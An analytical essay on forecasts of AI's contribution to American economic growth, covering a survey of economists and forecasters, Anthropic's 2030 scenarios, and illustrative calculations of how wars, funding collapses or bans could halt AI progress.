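Published estimates of AI's contribution to growth range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to scenarios in which the whole economy grows by 30% a year. None of the central estimates is zero, but most leave out wars, crashes and bans, so they give little idea of how likely zero is.

### What forecasters expected

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents predicted American growth under three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, and estimated how likely each scenario was.

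| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reviews research like a capable PhD student; does half of one-day freelance programming jobs | 39% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Does almost all five-day programming jobs; helps to run laboratories | 47% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Outperforms people at most mental and physical work | 14% | 3.3% |

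Taking everything into account, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year, both in 2025–29 and in 2045–49. That is slightly above the 2.4% of the previous five years and higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison. Those eight range from 1.9% to 2.1%. The economists' most common reason for expecting so little from such capable AI was that firms would adopt it slowly.

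Only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey, and the forecasting page prominently displayed past growth, which may have pulled their answers towards past rates. A median is also a poor guide to rare events. Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.5% in peacetime and −3% in a war, and gives war a 10% chance. Her mean forecast is 1.95%, but her median stays close to 2.5%.

### The low end of the forecasts

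Respondents also gave a low forecast, which they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below. Economists' median low forecast was 1.0% a year for 2025–29 and 0.4% for 2045–49. About a quarter of the economists gave a low forecast of zero or less for 2025–29, so they saw at least a 10% chance of no growth over those five years.

Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each person's low, middle and high forecasts, then averaged the curves within each group. The averaged curves give the chance that average growth is below zero.

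| Group | Chance for 2025–29 | Chance for 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| AI experts | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| General public | 4.2% | 5.4% |

These figures depend on the shape of the curve, and a bell curve gives little weight to rare disasters. Zero growth over five years would also be much worse than a recession. If output would otherwise grow by 2.5% a year, it would have to end up nearly 12% below that path. Even if the United States recovered none of the 6.6% of GDP that Bloomberg Economics expects it to lose in a war over Taiwan, five-year growth would average about 1.1% a year, close to the economists' low forecast.

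Zero total growth in a single year is far more common. American output shrank in nine of the 76 years from 1950 to 2025. At that rate, the chance of at least one such year in a decade is roughly 70%. In six of the nine, output fell by less than 1%, so an extra percentage point of growth from AI would have prevented the decline.

### War and unrest in the forecasters' reasons

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, lists trade wars, global conflicts and political instability among the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth. Some economists also mentioned war and the collapse of society as possible results of rapid AI progress.

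Forecasters handled these risks differently in their individual explanations. One economist, who predicted 4% growth for 2025–29, considered large conflicts and pandemics unlikely before 2030 and left them out of the forecast. A superforecaster suggested that a "Luddite revolt" might deliberately slow AI, but still expected growth of 8% a year in 2045–49. Another economist's low forecast for that period was −2% if AI progress was rapid, because automation could concentrate income so much that consumer spending collapsed. Imas's model includes a similar danger.

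A few answers were far more extreme. One economist saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2050 and entered a low forecast of −100%, meaning that economic activity would end. A superforecaster who had put the chance of human extinction at 40% if someone built AI as generally capable as people also entered −100%. In these forecasts, the economy ends because AI became too powerful. The survey's chances of negative growth therefore combine futures in which AI progress halts with futures in which AI becomes too powerful, so they cannot be read as the chance that AI fails.

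### The "slow" scenario and today's AI

Much of the slow scenario has already happened. In that scenario, AI systems rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, and people still make almost all breakthroughs. But *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

Programming has probably passed the slow scenario too. In August 2025 the best model completed half the software tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes. If that length has doubled every 131 days since, as METR's trend suggests, it passed eight hours around April 2026 and is now about 29 hours. That is well short of the moderate scenario, in which AI does almost all five-day tasks.

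The match is inexact because METR's tasks differ from freelance work, and the survey counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a professional. The slow scenario also includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually expected robots to lag behind other kinds of AI.

If AI progress halted now, the economists' forecasts for the slow scenario would be a reasonable first guide to what would follow. They expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.0% a year in 2025–29, almost exactly its recent rate. AI could still be adding to growth in that forecast by making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Nobody asked the economists what growth would be without AI, and the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects 0.8%. Even in the slow scenario, the economists expected people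 to use generative AI for 25% of working hours by 2050, up from about 3% in 2024. Some of that increase could come from better models, since the scenario limits AI's abilities only until 2030.

Opinion about AI's abilities was already changing when the survey closed. In a related survey in February and early March 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance instead of 10%. The median growth forecast for 2025–29 was still 2.5%.

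This fits another of the study's results. Among these economists, disagreement about the likelihood of the three scenarios explained only 0.3% of the variation in growth forecasts for 2025–29. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario explained 16%, and most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Knowing how fast AI will improve would therefore have done little to settle their growth forecasts, whereas Cunningham had concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about that speed. But the survey had no scenario in which progress stopped completely, and respondents may have imagined different AI abilities for the same scenario.

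### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030, without saying how likely each one is.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Growth by 2030 | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | Less than half a point higher | 59% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | About twice the normal rate | 56% |
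| Extreme | +32.4% | 15% a year | 45% |

The modest scenario was chosen to resemble low estimates such as those of Acemoglu, who was among the economists who commented on a draft. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Anthropic lists no criticism that the modest scenario is too optimistic.

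AI raises output in all three scenarios because the researchers assume that people use it and that it saves work. The model leaves out policy responses, financial disruption and catastrophes, so it can't show what a ban, a crash or a war would do.

Those omissions could matter more than the choice of scenario. Bloomberg's estimate of what a Taiwan war would cost the United States is about four times the gain from AI in the modest scenario. In the substantial scenario, GDP would still be about 1% higher with a war than in a peaceful economy without AI, provided the war did not reduce the gain from AI.

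### Multiplying the odds

The chance that a shock causes a lasting halt in AI progress is a product of three probabilities:

chance of the shock × chance that it halts AI × chance that the halt lasts

Each probability after the first assumes that the previous step has happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a blockade of Taiwan within ten years, a 50% chance that such a blockade halts AI progress, and a 20% chance that the halt then lasts at least five years. The result is

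0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.02

or 2%. These numbers are examples chosen to show the method, not estimates. The result is also very sensitive to them. If each of the three could be half or twice as large, the answer could be anywhere from 0.25% to 16%.

Adding other causes requires one more step. If a blockade, a funding collapse and a political ban had independent chances of 2%, 3% and 2% of causing a lasting halt, the chance of at least one would be

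1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.068

or 6.8%. The simple sum of 7% is slightly too high because it counts cases with two causes twice.

These probabilities depend on the length of the period. If 6.8% is the chance over ten years and the risk is the same each year, the chance varies with the period as follows.

| Period | Chance that at least one lasting halt begins |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 6.8% |
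| 20 years | 13% |
| 30 years | 19% |

The chance that AI is halted on any particular date does not keep rising this way, because halts end. If each lasted exactly five years, AI would be halted on a given date only if a halt had begun in the previous five years, which has a 3.5% chance. The yearly risk of a halt is also unlikely to stay constant. For example, a cutoff of Taiwanese chips would do less damage once factories elsewhere could replace more of them.

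A zero contribution is less likely than a halt, because people would keep adopting existing models after progress stopped. In the earlier example, AI still added 0.11 percentage points a year between 8 and 16 years after the models stopped improving, so a five-year halt would end long before AI's contribution reached zero. If 20% of halts lasted at least five years and halts kept ending at the same rate, about 0.6% would last at least 16 years. The chance of a blockade causing a halt that long would then be 0.06%, compared with 2% for a five-year halt. A worldwide ban might last much longer than this assumes, since governments could renew it indefinitely. Limits on using AI could also reduce its contribution even if models kept improving.

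### When one shock causes another

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. A war over Taiwan would also frighten investors, cut off trade and leave data-centre developers unable to repay their loans. A funding collapse might leave too little money to replace lost chip factories.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war and a 20% chance of a funding collapse over ten years. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 2%. If a war made a funding collapse 80% likely, the chance of both would be 8%. Suppose also that either shock alone has a 5% chance of causing a lasting halt, but that both together have a 40% chance.

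| | Independent | War usually ends the boom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exactly one shock | 26% | 14% |
| Chance of both | 2% | 8% |
| Chance of a lasting halt | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Because the shocks are linked, the same decade tends to have both or neither. This lowers the chance of at least one shock but nearly doubles the chance of a lasting halt. These numbers are again only illustrations.

Other links between the causes reduce the risk. If models stopped improving for technical reasons, fewer people would lose their jobs to AI, so opposition might fade. Governments might also have less reason to fight over chips. Very fast progress would make technical limits less of a threat but give voters and rival governments more to fear. A backlash might then come too late to prevent much of AI's gain in output. In a war, government money could also replace some private investment.

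### A depression followed by an invasion

In a severe combined case, a depression would be followed by a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The earlier model of installed compute assumes that 10% of chips are retired each year and that companies add 210 units to a stock of 100 in a normal year. In the depression they add only 30, so the total reaches 120 after retirements. After the invasion, supply falls to 21 units a year.

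| Year | Depression, then invasion | Normal year, then invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 300 |
| 2 | 129 | 291 |
| 3 | 137 | 283 |
| 5 | 151 | 269 |

The depression hardly affects the number of chips that arrive after the invasion, because buyers would want all 21 units anyway. Most of the damage occurs before the invasion, because the depression leaves the industry with a smaller stock when the supply is cut off.

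Research would slow as well. If laboratories halved their research effort, Tadepalli's model implies that algorithms would become about 3.4 times as efficient in five years. Together with 51% more computing power, that would be roughly a fivefold improvement. At today's pace, with computing power tripling and efficiency rising 2.5-fold each year, the same improvement takes about ten months.

AI progress would therefore continue, but very slowly. Recovery would also be harder than after an invasion alone, because governments and companies would have to pay for new chip factories during a depression. Total growth would almost certainly fall below zero for a year or more.
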